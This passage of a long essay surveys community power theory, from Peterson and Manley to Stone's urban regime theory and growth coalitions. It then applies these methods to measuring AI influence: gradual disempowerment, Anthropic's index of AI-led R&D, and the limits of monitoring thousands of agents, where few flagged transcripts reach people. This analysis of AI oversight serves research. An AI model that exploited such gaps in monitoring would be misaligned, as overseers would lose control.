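During New York City's fiscal crisis in 1975, a Financial Control Board took charge of the city's debts. Stone and Whelan think this made it hard to keep treating city politics as independent of the economy. Researchers turned to asking how much choice a city government has.

Paul Peterson's influential *City Limits* (1981) argued that everyone in a city has an interest in its economic growth, and that this interest overrides other policy aims. Firms and well-off residents can move, and the federal system does little to even out cities' finances, so a city that loses its wealthier taxpayers also loses the money for its schools and parks.

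Some invented numbers show how this works. A city taxes property worth $2 billion at 2 per cent and collects $40 million. It raises the rate to 2.5 per cent, hoping to collect $50 million and spend the extra money on clinics in poor districts. If a fifth of the tax base disappears as firms leave, the city is taxing $1.6 billion and collects $40 million again. In general, raising the rate from t₀ to t₁ brings in nothing extra if the share of the tax base that leaves is

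1 − t₀/t₁

which here is 1 − 2/2.5 = 0.2.

If Peterson is right, who governs matters less. A council that fears losing investment will favour growth whether or not the chamber of commerce asks it to. In Dahl's terms, p₁ and p₂ are nearly equal, so the chamber has almost no measurable power over the council, although its members get what they want. Peterson made an exception for basic services. According to Schumaker, he thought economic elites had little to do with how cities allocated these, and that influence over them was more dispersed.

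Molotch objected that the push for growth often comes from a small set of businesses that profit from it, rather than from a need all residents share. Jason Hackworth later argued that institutions that control cities' access to capital use that control to impose particular policies. On his account, what Peterson called the market is partly a political struggle between unequal sides.

It also matters how much of the tax base would leave. If only 5 per cent left, the invented city would collect $47.5 million and could build most of its clinics. Even a city that badly needs growth has to decide how to pursue it. Competition for investment may explain why New Haven wanted a new downtown, but it doesn't explain why the city sold the First New Haven National Bank its site when the general policy was to lease. A decisional study can show whose view prevailed in that decision.

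Marxist writers also connected politics to the economy. James O'Connor argued that governments face an unresolvable conflict between helping businesses accumulate capital and keeping the public's support. State autonomy theorists held that government institutions can pursue aims of their own. Peterson and the Marxists had little else in common, but both made it seem less important to know who led a city.

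### Manley's critique of revised pluralism

By then the leading pluralists had changed many of their views. In 1976 Dahl and the economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote that business was much more powerful than an ordinary interest group. They called for major structural reforms and a redistribution of wealth and income. Lindblom ended *Politics and Markets* (1977) by saying that the large private corporation does not fit democratic theory. In 1982 Dahl argued that a decentralised socialist economy could be compatible with pluralist democracy.

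John Manley, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *Neo-Pluralism* that Dahl and Lindblom could not remain pluralists if business had as many advantages as they now admitted. He called the old theory pluralism I and the revised one pluralism II. Pluralism, he said, requires at least a rough balance among groups, and these advantages meant there was none. He added that Dahl and Lindblom had never said how unequal the groups could become before the theory was false.

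Manley also thought that their proposals contradicted each other. They wanted major reforms but expected them to come in small steps, through the institutions whose defects made reform necessary. They wanted more equality without saying how much inequality was just. They partly blamed the public's attachment to private ownership for the lack of change, although neither major party had ever offered voters a choice between capitalism and socialism.

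Manley preferred class analysis, which starts from Marx's division between people who own the means of production and people who don't. On this view, the government of a capitalist country exists to protect private property, so we should expect inequality to last.

The objection about balance is Manley's strongest. Dahl had told elite theorists to say in advance what would prove them wrong, and pluralists should have done the same. But class analysis has this problem too. Manley allows that a capitalist government may regulate or even expropriate individual capitalists when they endanger the system as a whole, so a victory and a defeat for business could both count as support for his theory. Dahl and Lindblom replied to him in 1983, and Manley answered them the same year in *Pluralism and Class*.

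### Why interest faded

Manley's article probably came too late to help much in ending the community power dispute. He wrote that pluralism was still the most widely accepted theory of power among American social scientists, and he focused on class analysis partly because the argument between pluralists and elite theorists had already received so much attention.

Domhoff dates the change earlier, saying that by the early 1970s most scholars thought the pluralists had won at the local level and were more interested in national power anyway. He had accepted this himself in 1967, though he later decided that he had given in too soon. His date fits quite well with the idea that researchers were tired of arguing about method, since by then they had spent more than a decade accusing each other of building their conclusions into their methods.

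The effort that case studies required is a weaker explanation for the decline. Dahl's study was just as laborious in 1961, when interest was growing, and Clark had shown by 1968 that researchers could cover many cities with short interviews. The workload did limit how many people could join in, but easier or better designs don't seem to have brought many researchers back.

Schumaker's own book is an example. In the 1980s he studied 29 issues in Lawrence, Kansas, including routine matters and demands that had never become public issues. He combined long interviews with surveys of what citizens wanted. These choices answered several old complaints about the decisional method. He found that elected representatives and citizens had more influence than economic elites, although better-off groups usually won when classes or neighbourhoods disagreed. He hoped others would repeat the study elsewhere,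 but in 2020 he wrote that his work had not significantly influenced the field.

Schumaker argues that political scientists have stopped wanting any paradigm, meaning a shared view of what to study, how to study it and what counts as knowledge. Those who study cities now write about particular problems such as policing, homelessness and affordable housing. This helps explain why no equally general theory replaced pluralism, but it is less helpful in explaining why pluralism lost its authority when it did. The riots and New York's fiscal crisis seem more important to the timing, because they raised questions about race and money that the classic studies had hardly addressed.

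The decline also depends partly on how later work is labeled. Stone and Whelan treat research on cities' economies as the approach that displaced pluralism. Schumaker counts much of the same work, including *City Limits*, research on the growth coalition and Stone's writing on urban regimes, as a second generation of pluralism. Researchers kept asking who shapes city policy, but fewer of them saw the question as a contest between Hunter and Dahl.

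### Where people still use the methods

Researchers kept using the methods after the dispute faded. Domhoff still uses all three, and assumes only that every large society has some power structure, however weak or fragmented. The positional method is practical for surveys of national elites because it gives researchers a list of people to interview, and Hoffmann-Lange was still setting out its steps in 2018.

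Penn State Extension, which brings the university's research to the public, teaches all three methods to people who work on local projects. Its guide, *Identifying Local Power Structures to Facilitate Community Development*, last updated in 2023, adds a fourth method, which looks for people active in several voluntary associations. The guide also warns that the technique readers choose will probably influence which types of leader they find. This is a mild version of the point that sociologists and political scientists had fought over.

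Its version of the decisional method is looser than Dahl's. The user traces at least one local decision and lists the people who took an active part, whether or not they got their way. Such a list would be poor evidence about who rules a town, but somebody who wants to open a clinic mainly needs to know whose help to ask for and who might get in the way. A few wrong names will only lead to some wasted telephone calls.

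## Urban regime theory: power as the capacity to govern

Hunter and Dahl had asked who controls whom, but Clarence Stone, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, treated the main question about power in cities as who can get things done and which partners they need. For example, a mayor who wants to rebuild a downtown needs to know whose help to ask for, and so does somebody who wants to open a clinic.

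Stone popularized the idea of an urban regime but did not invent it. As *Urban Regime Theory* notes, Susan and Norman Fainstein wrote about regimes in 1983 and Stephen Elkin in 1987.

### Power over and power to

Stone (1993), in *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, distinguishes two kinds of power. The first, "power over", is the kind Dahl defined. Overcoming resistance takes a lot of resources, so Stone agrees with the pluralists that no group could control a whole city this way. But he thinks this is true almost everywhere, so it tells us little about any particular city.

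"Power to" is the ability to act that people gain by combining their resources. A city government can take land, build roads and issue permits, but it usually can't open department stores or finance office towers. Stone gave elections less weight than pluralists did because he rejected their assumption that elected officials had enough authority to carry out their policies as long as they stayed popular. A mayor often governs with different people from those who put her in office.

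Some invented figures show how the two kinds of power differ. A city is considering a large rebuilding programme.

| Who works on the programme | Chance that it succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| City hall and downtown business | 80% |
| City hall alone | 10% |
| Downtown business alone | 5% |

If business withdraws, the chance falls by 70 percentage points, and if city hall withdraws, it falls by 75. These add up to far more than 80 because each partner is nearly indispensable, so we can't divide the credit as if power were a fixed quantity. Much of the later argument about Stone's work is over which partner chose the programme, which these figures don't show.

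### Atlanta from 1946 to 1988

*Regime Politics* (Stone 1989) begins with the end of Georgia's white primary in 1946. Until then, the Democratic Party had kept Black voters out of the primaries that decided most elections in the state. Afterwards, Atlanta's Black voters gained strength, while white businessmen continued to control most of the money. The leaders of the two groups formed a coalition rather than fight each other for the city.

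| Partner | What it brought | What it gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City hall | Legal authority and public money | Programmes it could not carry out alone |
| Downtown business | Investment, organisation and contacts | Redevelopment and a say in the city's agenda |
| Black middle-class leaders | Votes | Gradual desegregation, land and business opportunities |

Business leaders in Atlanta had more to offer than investment. Stone and Whelan recall that anyone there who wanted credit, donations, technical advice or favourable press coverage was likely to end up dealing with the civic network around the downtown elite. This made business leaders useful even to people with no interest in downtown property.

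The coalition still had to give each member a reason to do its share, because a member that expects to benefit anyway may leave the work to others. Stone argued that it did this through selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to those who cooperate. In Atlanta these included land for the Atlanta University complex, deposits in Black-owned banks, donations to Black charities and work for Black estate agents and builders. Members also supported projects that gave them nothing, because they expected help with their own projects later.

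The partners handled desegregation in much the same way. Atlanta Studies' *The Atlanta Way* (2021) describes historian Kevin Kruse's account of how Mayor William Hartsfield, who thought open white supremacy was bad for business, negotiated desegregation with Black leaders, particularly ministers. These leaders urged Black residents to be patient to avoid provoking a white backlash. Hartsfield began calling Atlanta "the city too busy to hate" in 1959.

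#### A mayor who tried to do without business

Maynard Jackson, who became Atlanta's first Black mayor after the 1973 election, owed much of his support to poorer Black residents. In *Clarence N. Stone*, a review of Stone's book, Pierre (1991) describes how Jackson drew neighbourhoods into city planning and challenged the downtown elite. This made him more popular with voters but alienated business leaders and potential investors. Stone concluded that Jackson's plans failed largely because the business elite and the white middle class quietly opposed them.

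Jackson's successor, Andrew Young, repaired relations with business. He moved much of his policy into public-private agencies insulated from political pressure, and described his job as seeing "that whites get some of the power and blacks get some of the money". The poor gained little power and, according to Pierre, Stone found that the benefits of growth had not reached them.

Jackson's time in office is some of the best evidence in the book because it gives a rough idea of what happens when city hall tries to act without business. Hunter had no comparable evidence. However, the mid-1970s were difficult for many American cities, so some of Jackson's plans might have failed anyway.

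Stone also reconstructed many major decisions made over four decades, and conflicts over land use were the most visible. Because he studied more than one administration, he could ask why mayors elected by different groups of voters ended up governing with much the same partners.

### How a researcher identifies a regime

Because a regime is informal, no official list names its members. To find one, a researcher has to answer four questions:

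- Who are the members, inside and outside government?
- What resources does each of them bring?
- What agenda do they share?
- How do they get one another to cooperate?

The researcher also has to show that the arrangement lasted. In the invented road dispute, the merchant Edith Marsh lost, but a regime researcher would also look at the next ten years. If the council, Marsh and the savings bank went on to build a hospital and a shopping street together, her defeat over the road would hardly matter. If they never worked together again, the town may not have had a regime.

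### Four agendas and what they require

Stone sorts regimes by what they try to do, in order of difficulty.

| Regime | Agenda | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance | Routine services and low taxes | Occasional approval from voters |
| Development | Changing land use to promote growth or stop decline | Power to take land, subsidies, private investment and agreement among a few institutions |
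| Middle-class progressive | Environmental protection, historic preservation, affordable housing | The same resources, plus organised citizens who support regulating developers |
| Lower-class opportunity expansion | Better schooling, training, jobs and chances to own homes and businesses | All of the above, plus mass participation and probably outside money |

A coalition survives only if its resources match its agenda. If it can't deliver what its members joined for, they leave.

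Development is easier than it looks because only a few institutions have to agree, and the programme produces contracts, fees and new buildings that its leaders can use to win over or divide opponents. The public only has to refrain from voting the mayor out. Development regimes can still lose. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, owners of small properties worried about taxes and used a referendum to stop a redevelopment programme.

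Expanding opportunities for poor residents is much harder because employers and residents each depend on what the other does. Young people who have seen many promises broken won't train for jobs they don't expect to get, and employers will stop offering jobs that nobody takes. The coalition has to change both expectations at once, and keep going for years before any politician can claim a success. Stone calls this type of regime largely hypothetical in the United States, though he saw hints of it in Baltimore, where the community organisation BUILD had joined the governing coalition.

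In *The Shortcomings of Rival Urban Theories*, Domhoff doubts that the typology describes much. He considers progressive regimes rare and sees no real cases of opportunity regimes. He also thinks maintenance regimes don't last, if they exist at all, because even cities in severe decline pursue growth. Flint, Michigan, ran large deficits after General Motors left, hoping that a car museum would bring tourists.

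Stone expected opportunity regimes to be rare because they are so demanding, so their rarity doesn't count against his theory. Maintenance regimes are a better test because they are the easiest to run. Stone explains their decline by arguing that they offer little to ambitious politicians or to business. Domhoff would attribute it to landowners, who keep pushing for growth. To choose between these explanations, we could look for cities where landowners were content but an ambitious mayor pushed for growth anyway.

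### Hunter reread

In his 1988 article "Preemptive Power", Stone returned to Hunter's *Community Power Structure* and argued that Hunter's critics had looked for the wrong kind of power. They wanted to see businessmen win open contests, but a group in a strong strategic position can prevail without many contests because others need its cooperation.

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A mayor who wants to do anything large needs resources that city hall doesn't have.
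2. One group has many of these resources and is well organised, so the mayor goes to it first.
3. Once they have worked together, it is cheaper for them to do so again than to find new partners.
4. The coalition can share its benefits with those who join and withhold them from those who don't.
5. Other groups therefore have good reason to join on the coalition's terms, and anyone who wants a different agenda has to build a rival coalition from nothing.

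In Dahl's version of power, resistance burdens the person who wants to dominate, whereas in urban regime theory, people who resist a governing coalition lose opportunities by staying outside it. This difference helps explain why Stone expected coalitions like Atlanta's to last, while pluralists expected coalitions to keep changing.

Stone had argued in an earlier article, *Systemic Power in Community Decision Making*, that ideas such as nondecisions and anticipated reactions left some patterns of influence unexplained, and that lasting features of the social and economic system also give some groups an advantage.

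This reading makes good sense of some of Hunter's evidence. On this reading, the governor went to "Mr. Treat" for advice because he needed Treat's cooperation, not because he took orders from him. But Stone's claim is also smaller than Hunter's, since officials in Stone's account have their own aims and bargain for them.

Researchers could treat a lack of conflict as proof of preemptive power, the same problem Merelman saw in arguments about nondecisions. We can avoid this problem with Stone's idea by looking at what happens when somebody tries to govern without the supposedly indispensable group. If Jackson had carried out his programme without business, Stone would have been wrong about Atlanta.

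Stone also applies the idea to New Haven, where he thinks the question is how Mayor Lee's programme survived despite displacing a fifth of the city's population. Federal money was available for rebuilding, and a few institutions could carry it out together. City hall had no similar inducements to work with other partners or reform the schools. On this view, Lee and the business leaders wanted redevelopment partly because they could do it. This fits the evidence better than a contest between Lee and the bank over who was in charge, though it doesn't show who settled the details.

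### The growth coalition as a rival theory

Harvey Molotch, John Logan and Domhoff begin their analysis with land rather than city government. In *Power at the Local Level*, Domhoff puts property owners at the core of the growth coalition and contrasts them with manufacturers. Manufacturers make money by selling goods and can move elsewhere, while landowners make money from rent and rising property prices, so they need people and businesses to come to where their land is.

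The landowners' natural allies are banks, utilities and department stores, whose business grows with the city, and newspapers, which gain readers and advertising. A newspaper publisher in San Jose, California, said he supported building over orchards because "trees do not read newspapers". Construction unions often join because growth brings jobs to their city, although Domhoff points out that local growth mostly affects where jobs go and doesn't increase the number in the country.

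The opponents of growth coalitions are usually residents. A street has exchange value to a developer, meaning the rent or sale price it can bring, while for residents it mainly has use value as a home near friends, schools and work. Growth coalition theorists expect conflict wherever building for exchange value threatens use value, so neighbourhood protests support their theory. They also expect landowners and their allies to be common on city councils and planning boards, and Domhoff cites numerous studies that found they were common on councils.

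The theory also explains why manufacturers are often missing from lists of local leaders, and why Hunter's forty included so few. Manufacturers can influence a city just by being able to leave, so they have less need to run it.

#### On what evidence do the theories differ?

The two theories agree about Atlanta, where Stone also thought business was the dominant partner. They differ more about why business dominated and whether that is normal.

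One disagreement between Stone and Domhoff is about preferences. Stone thinks people's aims change as they work together and learn what is feasible. Domhoff objects that this would make profit optional for developers and attachment to their homes optional for residents.

Suppose a mayor values better schools at 10 and a new downtown at 5, but thinks her chance of success is 20 per cent with the schools and 80 per cent with the downtown. The schools are worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 to her, and the downtown 5 × 0.8 = 4. She chooses the downtown although she still cares more about schools, so her choice doesn't show that her preferences have changed. To find out whether they have, we could see what she does when new money raises the schools' chance to 60 per cent. The schools would then be worth 6, and if she still chose the downtown, her preferences would probably have changed. Domhoff seems right about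 landowners, whose income depends on growth, but Stone could still be right about mayors.

San Francisco is harder for Stone's theory to explain. He has warned that groups that only resist may become isolated and miss the chance to help form a new regime. According to Domhoff, San Francisco's landowners conceded nothing, and did not negotiate over affordable housing, until activists had fought motorways and tower blocks with lawsuits, demonstrations and ballot measures. A group with few resources may be able to enter a coalition only by making itself harder to ignore. This shows that "power over" still matters, although the activists eventually gained partly by cooperating, as Stone would expect.

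Other evidence favours Stone. New York City had a progressive housing policy for many years, and Stone notes that it rested partly on money from labour unions. If a city can pursue a different agenda once a different partner supplies the resources, it matters which partners are available. The evidence from school desegregation is less clear. Stone and Whelan cite the sociologist Robert Crain, who found that desegregation went peacefully where civic elites got involved, as in Atlanta and Baltimore, and could easily turn violent where they didn't, as in Boston and New Orleans. An elite that helps to desegregate schools does more than raise rents, but Atlanta's leaders also thought racial violence would frighten investors.

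Domhoff's best objection is that Stone takes the weakness of American city governments for granted. Domhoff argues that between 1890 and 1920, when workers and socialists were winning local power, growth coalitions promoted reforms that made city governments easier for them to control. If so, mayors depend on business partly because earlier business leaders arranged it. Stone's account of why a mayor needs partners could still be correct, but it would leave out these earlier reforms.

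### Objections to regime theory

#### Calling any coalition a regime

Almost every city has some cooperation between officials and private groups, so a researcher could find a "regime" anywhere. Pierre saw this problem in Stone's book. If the governing coalition means everyone with political power, then anyone with influence belongs to it by definition, and finding that the coalition governs adds no information.

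Researchers can avoid this by identifying the members from their resources and record of cooperation before looking at who got what. They also have to be willing to report that a city has no regime. This would make the term more useful, but it doesn't supply the general explanations that some scholars want. Wang reports in *The Extent of Policy Integration and the Formation of Urban Regimes* that many, including Stone, were dissatisfied with how little theory regime research contained. Adding types of regime can make this worse. Stone's Atlanta study explained why different mayors chose similar partners, whereas a label such as "progressive regime" may only describe what a city is doing.

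#### Explaining change

Stone found stability more puzzling than change, and Pierre thought a major weakness of Stone's method was how it accounted for change. The influence of the coalition's Black members grew enormously as Atlanta's mayors changed from Hartsfield to Jackson to Young, but Stone counted a single regime because the central members and the way they cooperated stayed the same. This rule is defensible, but a researcher who gave more weight to the balance between the partners could have counted two or three regimes.

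Stone does give one reason for regimes to change, which is that members leave a coalition that can't deliver. He later saw signs that Atlanta's biracial coalition was failing to adapt to new problems (*The Atlanta Experience Re‐examined*, 2001). Change can also come from outside the coalition. *Now and Then* describes how the sit-ins that began in Greensboro, North Carolina, spread to Atlanta and set younger Black residents against older ones. The coalition's bargain over gradual desegregation helps explain this division.

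By 2009 Stone himself had narrowed the claim, writing with Whelan that the idea of a regime was particularly useful for studying the postwar alliances that rebuilt American downtowns. They thought these alliances were fading. They also conceded that research on regimes had focused on people at the top and largely left out how everyone else coped with the rebuilt city.

#### Cities outside the United States

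Stone did not design his types for other countries. American cities have weak parties, make many of their own decisions about land and depend heavily on private investment. According to *Community Power Studies*, European scholars have long pointed out that business may have little reason to get involved in local politics where national government works differently.

Domhoff accepts that growth coalition theory has the same limitation. He thinks land is more of a commodity in the United States than in any industrial democracy in Europe. In 1980, public bodies owned 46 per cent of the housing in England and 37 per cent in France, but less than 1 per cent in the United States.

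Researchers have still used Stone's ideas abroad. *Explaining ‘power to’* (2015) studies how a regime formed in Turin, an old industrial city in Italy. It criticises earlier work for treating relations between public and private bodies as static. It examines how the local elite came to share a view of the city's future, and whether the new agenda came from separate negotiations in each policy field or from a joint effort. Researchers can ask these questions in any country, even where none of Stone's four types fits.

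## Reputation and formal position as evidence about AI systems

In Stone's account, Atlanta's business leaders had influence because no mayor could rebuild the city without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about people in general. It argues that companies and governments serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers and taxpayers. If AI systems take over most of the work, people become easier to ignore, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

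To find out whether this is happening, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence in three areas.

- **Economy:** AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.
- **Culture:** how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are.
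- **State:** the role of AI in legal processes, policy and security, whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and how complex legislation is (a rough guide to whether people can understand it).

These are suggestions for research, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that researchers often lack an external reference point for such measurements. The measure of corporate decisions also raises most of the problems debated in the community power dispute. Suppose a manager asks for a new warehouse somewhere in the north, an AI system picks one site out of 200, and the board approves it. A reputational researcher would ask the staff who chose the site, and might hear that the AI system did. A positional researcher would find the board's approval in the minutes and credit the board.

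### Anthropic's index of who leads

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published an index based on judgements about who leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to show the public how far AI is building its own next version. The index rates tasks in the company's AI research and development on a scale from AL0 to AL5 devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the definitions and most of the results. The share for AL3 is calculated by subtraction.

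| Level | Meaning | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from no AI involvement to less than AL3 | Less than 10% |

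In February the share at AL4 had been under 1 per cent.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that in July researchers sampled 20 per cent of activity each week and that an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks. Claude's role in the classification is comparable to one of Hunter's forty leaders also serving as a judge.

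The index is only partly reputational, because the rater works from records of particular tasks and doesn't assess who is influential in general. But the result is still a judgement about who led, so the old objections to the reputational method apply to it.

#### What does "leads" mean?

In ordinary speech, the leader of a project is the person who decides what it is for. At AL4, a human still decides this by writing the prompt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, likewise describes people supplying the goal and Claude working out the method, and reports that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals. Claude resembles the "effectors" who got decisions carried out in Syracuse.

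This makes 26 per cent a poor estimate of Claude's share of influence, though Claude does have some. The prompt "make training faster" leaves far more to decide than a list of twelve steps, and either could start an AL4 task. To tell them apart, a rater would need to record who chose the goal, who chose the method and who could reject the result.

The phrase "share of work" is ambiguous too. Suppose people direct 100 tasks closely, and the company then gives Claude 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads

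35 / 135 ≈ 26%

of the tasks, although people direct the original 100 exactly as before. Anthropic does use Claude for such extra work. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measures of the "fraction of work done by AIs" for this reason, since having AI changes what work a company does. TecnoAndroid reports that a comparison with tasks from January 2026 found no increase in entirely new tasks for humans. That helps with a different problem, people moving to work that the index overlooks, but it doesn't show how many of Claude's tasks are extra.

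Asking employees instead of a model doesn't remove the ambiguity. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, and estimated that doubling its overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. So the employees' answer could mean that Anthropic was close to doubling its progress or far from it, depending on what "productivity" means.

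METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Narrower questions would help, as they did in studies of cities. "Whose proposal did your team follow in its last three disagreements about what to test?" is easier to answer consistently than "Does Claude lead your work?"

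#### Prestige

Employees who have heard that a model is brilliant may credit it with their colleagues' ideas. They may also check its work less carefully, which would increase its influence. Gamson made this point about people with a reputation for influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and society. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. He also recalls the idea that economic indices can help bring about what they are meant to measure. A published claim that Claude leads a quarter of a company's research might encourage other companies to delegate more. It might also provoke regulators or employees to resist, and Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving such resistance out of their scenario. A survey of AI's reputation can therefore help predict how people will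 treat AI systems, even if the reputation is wrong.

#### Raters with an interest

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, but it isn't clear whether a high or a low number would serve it better. A high number is good advertising for Claude and supports the company's argument that the world should consider slowing AI development. It could also worry regulators and lead to restrictions on the company.

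The choice of rater is a more specific problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model can be biased without a motive, because Claude agents leave long written records of their work, while an engineer who spends an afternoon deciding which experiments to skip may leave one line in Slack. New Haven's archives were similarly biased towards groups that kept minutes.

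We can estimate how much a lenient rater would matter. Let t be the true share of tasks that Claude leads, s the proportion of those that the rater recognises, and f the proportion of other tasks that the rater wrongly adds. The reported share is

s × t + f × (1 − t)

With t = 18%, s = 90% and f = 12%, this comes to 26 per cent, so the index would overstate the true share by nearly half. But an equally lenient rater in February would have reported about 12 per cent even if Claude had led nothing, and the figure reported that month was under 1 per cent. Constant leniency therefore can't explain much of the August result.

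The leniency may not have been constant. A rater is most likely to misjudge tasks on the border between AL3 and AL4, and there may have been few of those in February. The large rise is still better supported than the exact figure of 26 per cent.

Independent human raters could test the level by re-rating only 400 of the 15,000 tasks, chosen at random, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. They would first have to agree on what counts as leading, and they would need to see the records. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

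METR has already had extensive access for a broader assessment, working with internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mainly AI that helped researchers. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

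This is compatible with Claude leading 26 per cent of tasks, if few of those are among the most important. An unweighted share can hide who wins on the large matters, as with the playgrounds and the parking garage in the invented city.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. People with access to the same records can still reach different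 conclusions, as Dahl and Domhoff did with the New Haven interviews.

### Titles for AI systems

A positional researcher could avoid these judgements by counting the posts that AI systems hold. The best-known example is Diella, a virtual minister in Albania. The prime minister, Edi Rama, announced Diella in September 2025 and said it would take over decisions on public tenders. A researcher working from a list of cabinet members would count Diella the same as any other minister.

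The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. A person is therefore legally answerable for the system. Diella's title doesn't show who decides a tender. To find that out, we would need to know who writes the criteria, who scores the bids, who can change the scores and who signs the contract. If officials do all of this and Diella only presents the results, the post is ceremonial. If the system's scores determine the winner, the people who choose the criteria and maintain the software may have more influence than the minister's title suggests, and the official who signs may have less.

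Most AI systems with some influence have no title. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they go in. A researcher working from Anthropic's list of directors and managers would find neither.

### When the law requires a human

In some fields, counting formal positions would find no AI systems, however much influence they had. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, so a table of directors like the one used to find interlocks can't include an AI system. The table would stay the same even if every board in Delaware adopted an AI system's recommendations without discussion.

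When the law requires a human decision-maker, a count of who formally makes decisions can't detect a shift in influence from people to an AI system. If a bank's loan officer must by law sign each of 300 decisions that a program has recommended, a positional count attributes all 300 to people, whether the officer investigated every application or simply agreed with the program each time. In this respect the count is worse than a biased survey, which could still show a trend if the bias stayed the same.

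Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect companies to have strong incentives to delegate authority to AI regardless of the spirit, or even the letter, of the law. An employee who must sign 300 decisions a day has a similar incentive. The rules can still help, because someone personally liable for a bad loan has a reason to read the file.

The law can also look beyond who formally makes a decision. European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Applying that test requires evidence of how the lender uses the score, which an organisation chart doesn't contain.

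### Permissions as positional data

Computer systems record what each person or program can do, which is a more useful kind of position. In the invented bank, the permissions might look like this, where 1 marks an action that someone can take alone.

| | Pay out a loan under $5,000 | Pay out a larger loan | Change the lending rules | Switch the program off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
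| Loan officer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head of lending | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program has no title, but it can commit the bank's money. The loan officer is formally the decision-maker under the bank's rules, but can't change the lending rules or stop the program. A researcher who updated the table every year could see whether the program was gaining permissions or people were losing them, even if nobody's job title changed.

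Such a table also helps separate delegation from a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't show that people are permanently disempowered, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The last two columns record some of these rights.

Access records can also show how people use their permissions. An officer who opened and approved 300 applications in 90 minutes spent an average of 18 seconds on each, too little time to read them. A log showing ten minutes per file is weaker evidence that the officer did read them, since the officer may have left each file open while doing something else. Records of overrides are needed to find out what happened when the officer and the program disagreed.

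Researchers would also have to work out who took each action. An agent that runs under an engineer's account may appear in the log as the engineer, much as data on interlocks could merge two directors with similar names. Agents can also hand work to other agents, so a table needs to show whether they pass on their permissions too. The scale makes this hard to do by hand. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company's system for reviewing their activity afterwards flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Engineers also supervise their own agents, so people see more than these 50 cases, but permission to intervene has little effect in cases that nobody looks at.

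Like a seat on a board, a permission shows potential power, which can disappear while the permission stays on record. For example, a bank's head of lending may have permission to switch off the program that assesses loans. If the bank has since dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a loan without the program, switching it off would stop the bank from lending.

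## Auditing disagreements between people and AI systems

A researcher can find out whether the people at such a bank still decide who gets a loan by applying the decisional method to the applications on which the loan officer and the program disagreed. In some ways this is easier than Dahl's work in New Haven, because a bank makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and keeps a file on each one. But the files usually leave out what the officer thought before reading the program's recommendation, so the researcher usually can't tell which cases were disagreements.

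### The procedure

An audit of the bank would go roughly like this.

1. Define the decision. "Whether to grant this application" will do. The list should include applications that the program settled without the officer.
2. Draw a random sample, taking a larger share of the decisions with high stakes.
3. Have the officer write down a decision before the program's recommendation appears.
4. Save the program's recommendation before the program receives any of the officer's notes.
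5. Follow each application until the bank pays out or finally refuses, including appeals and changes by managers.
6. Compare the outcome with the two initial positions, and score it for the officer, the program or neither.

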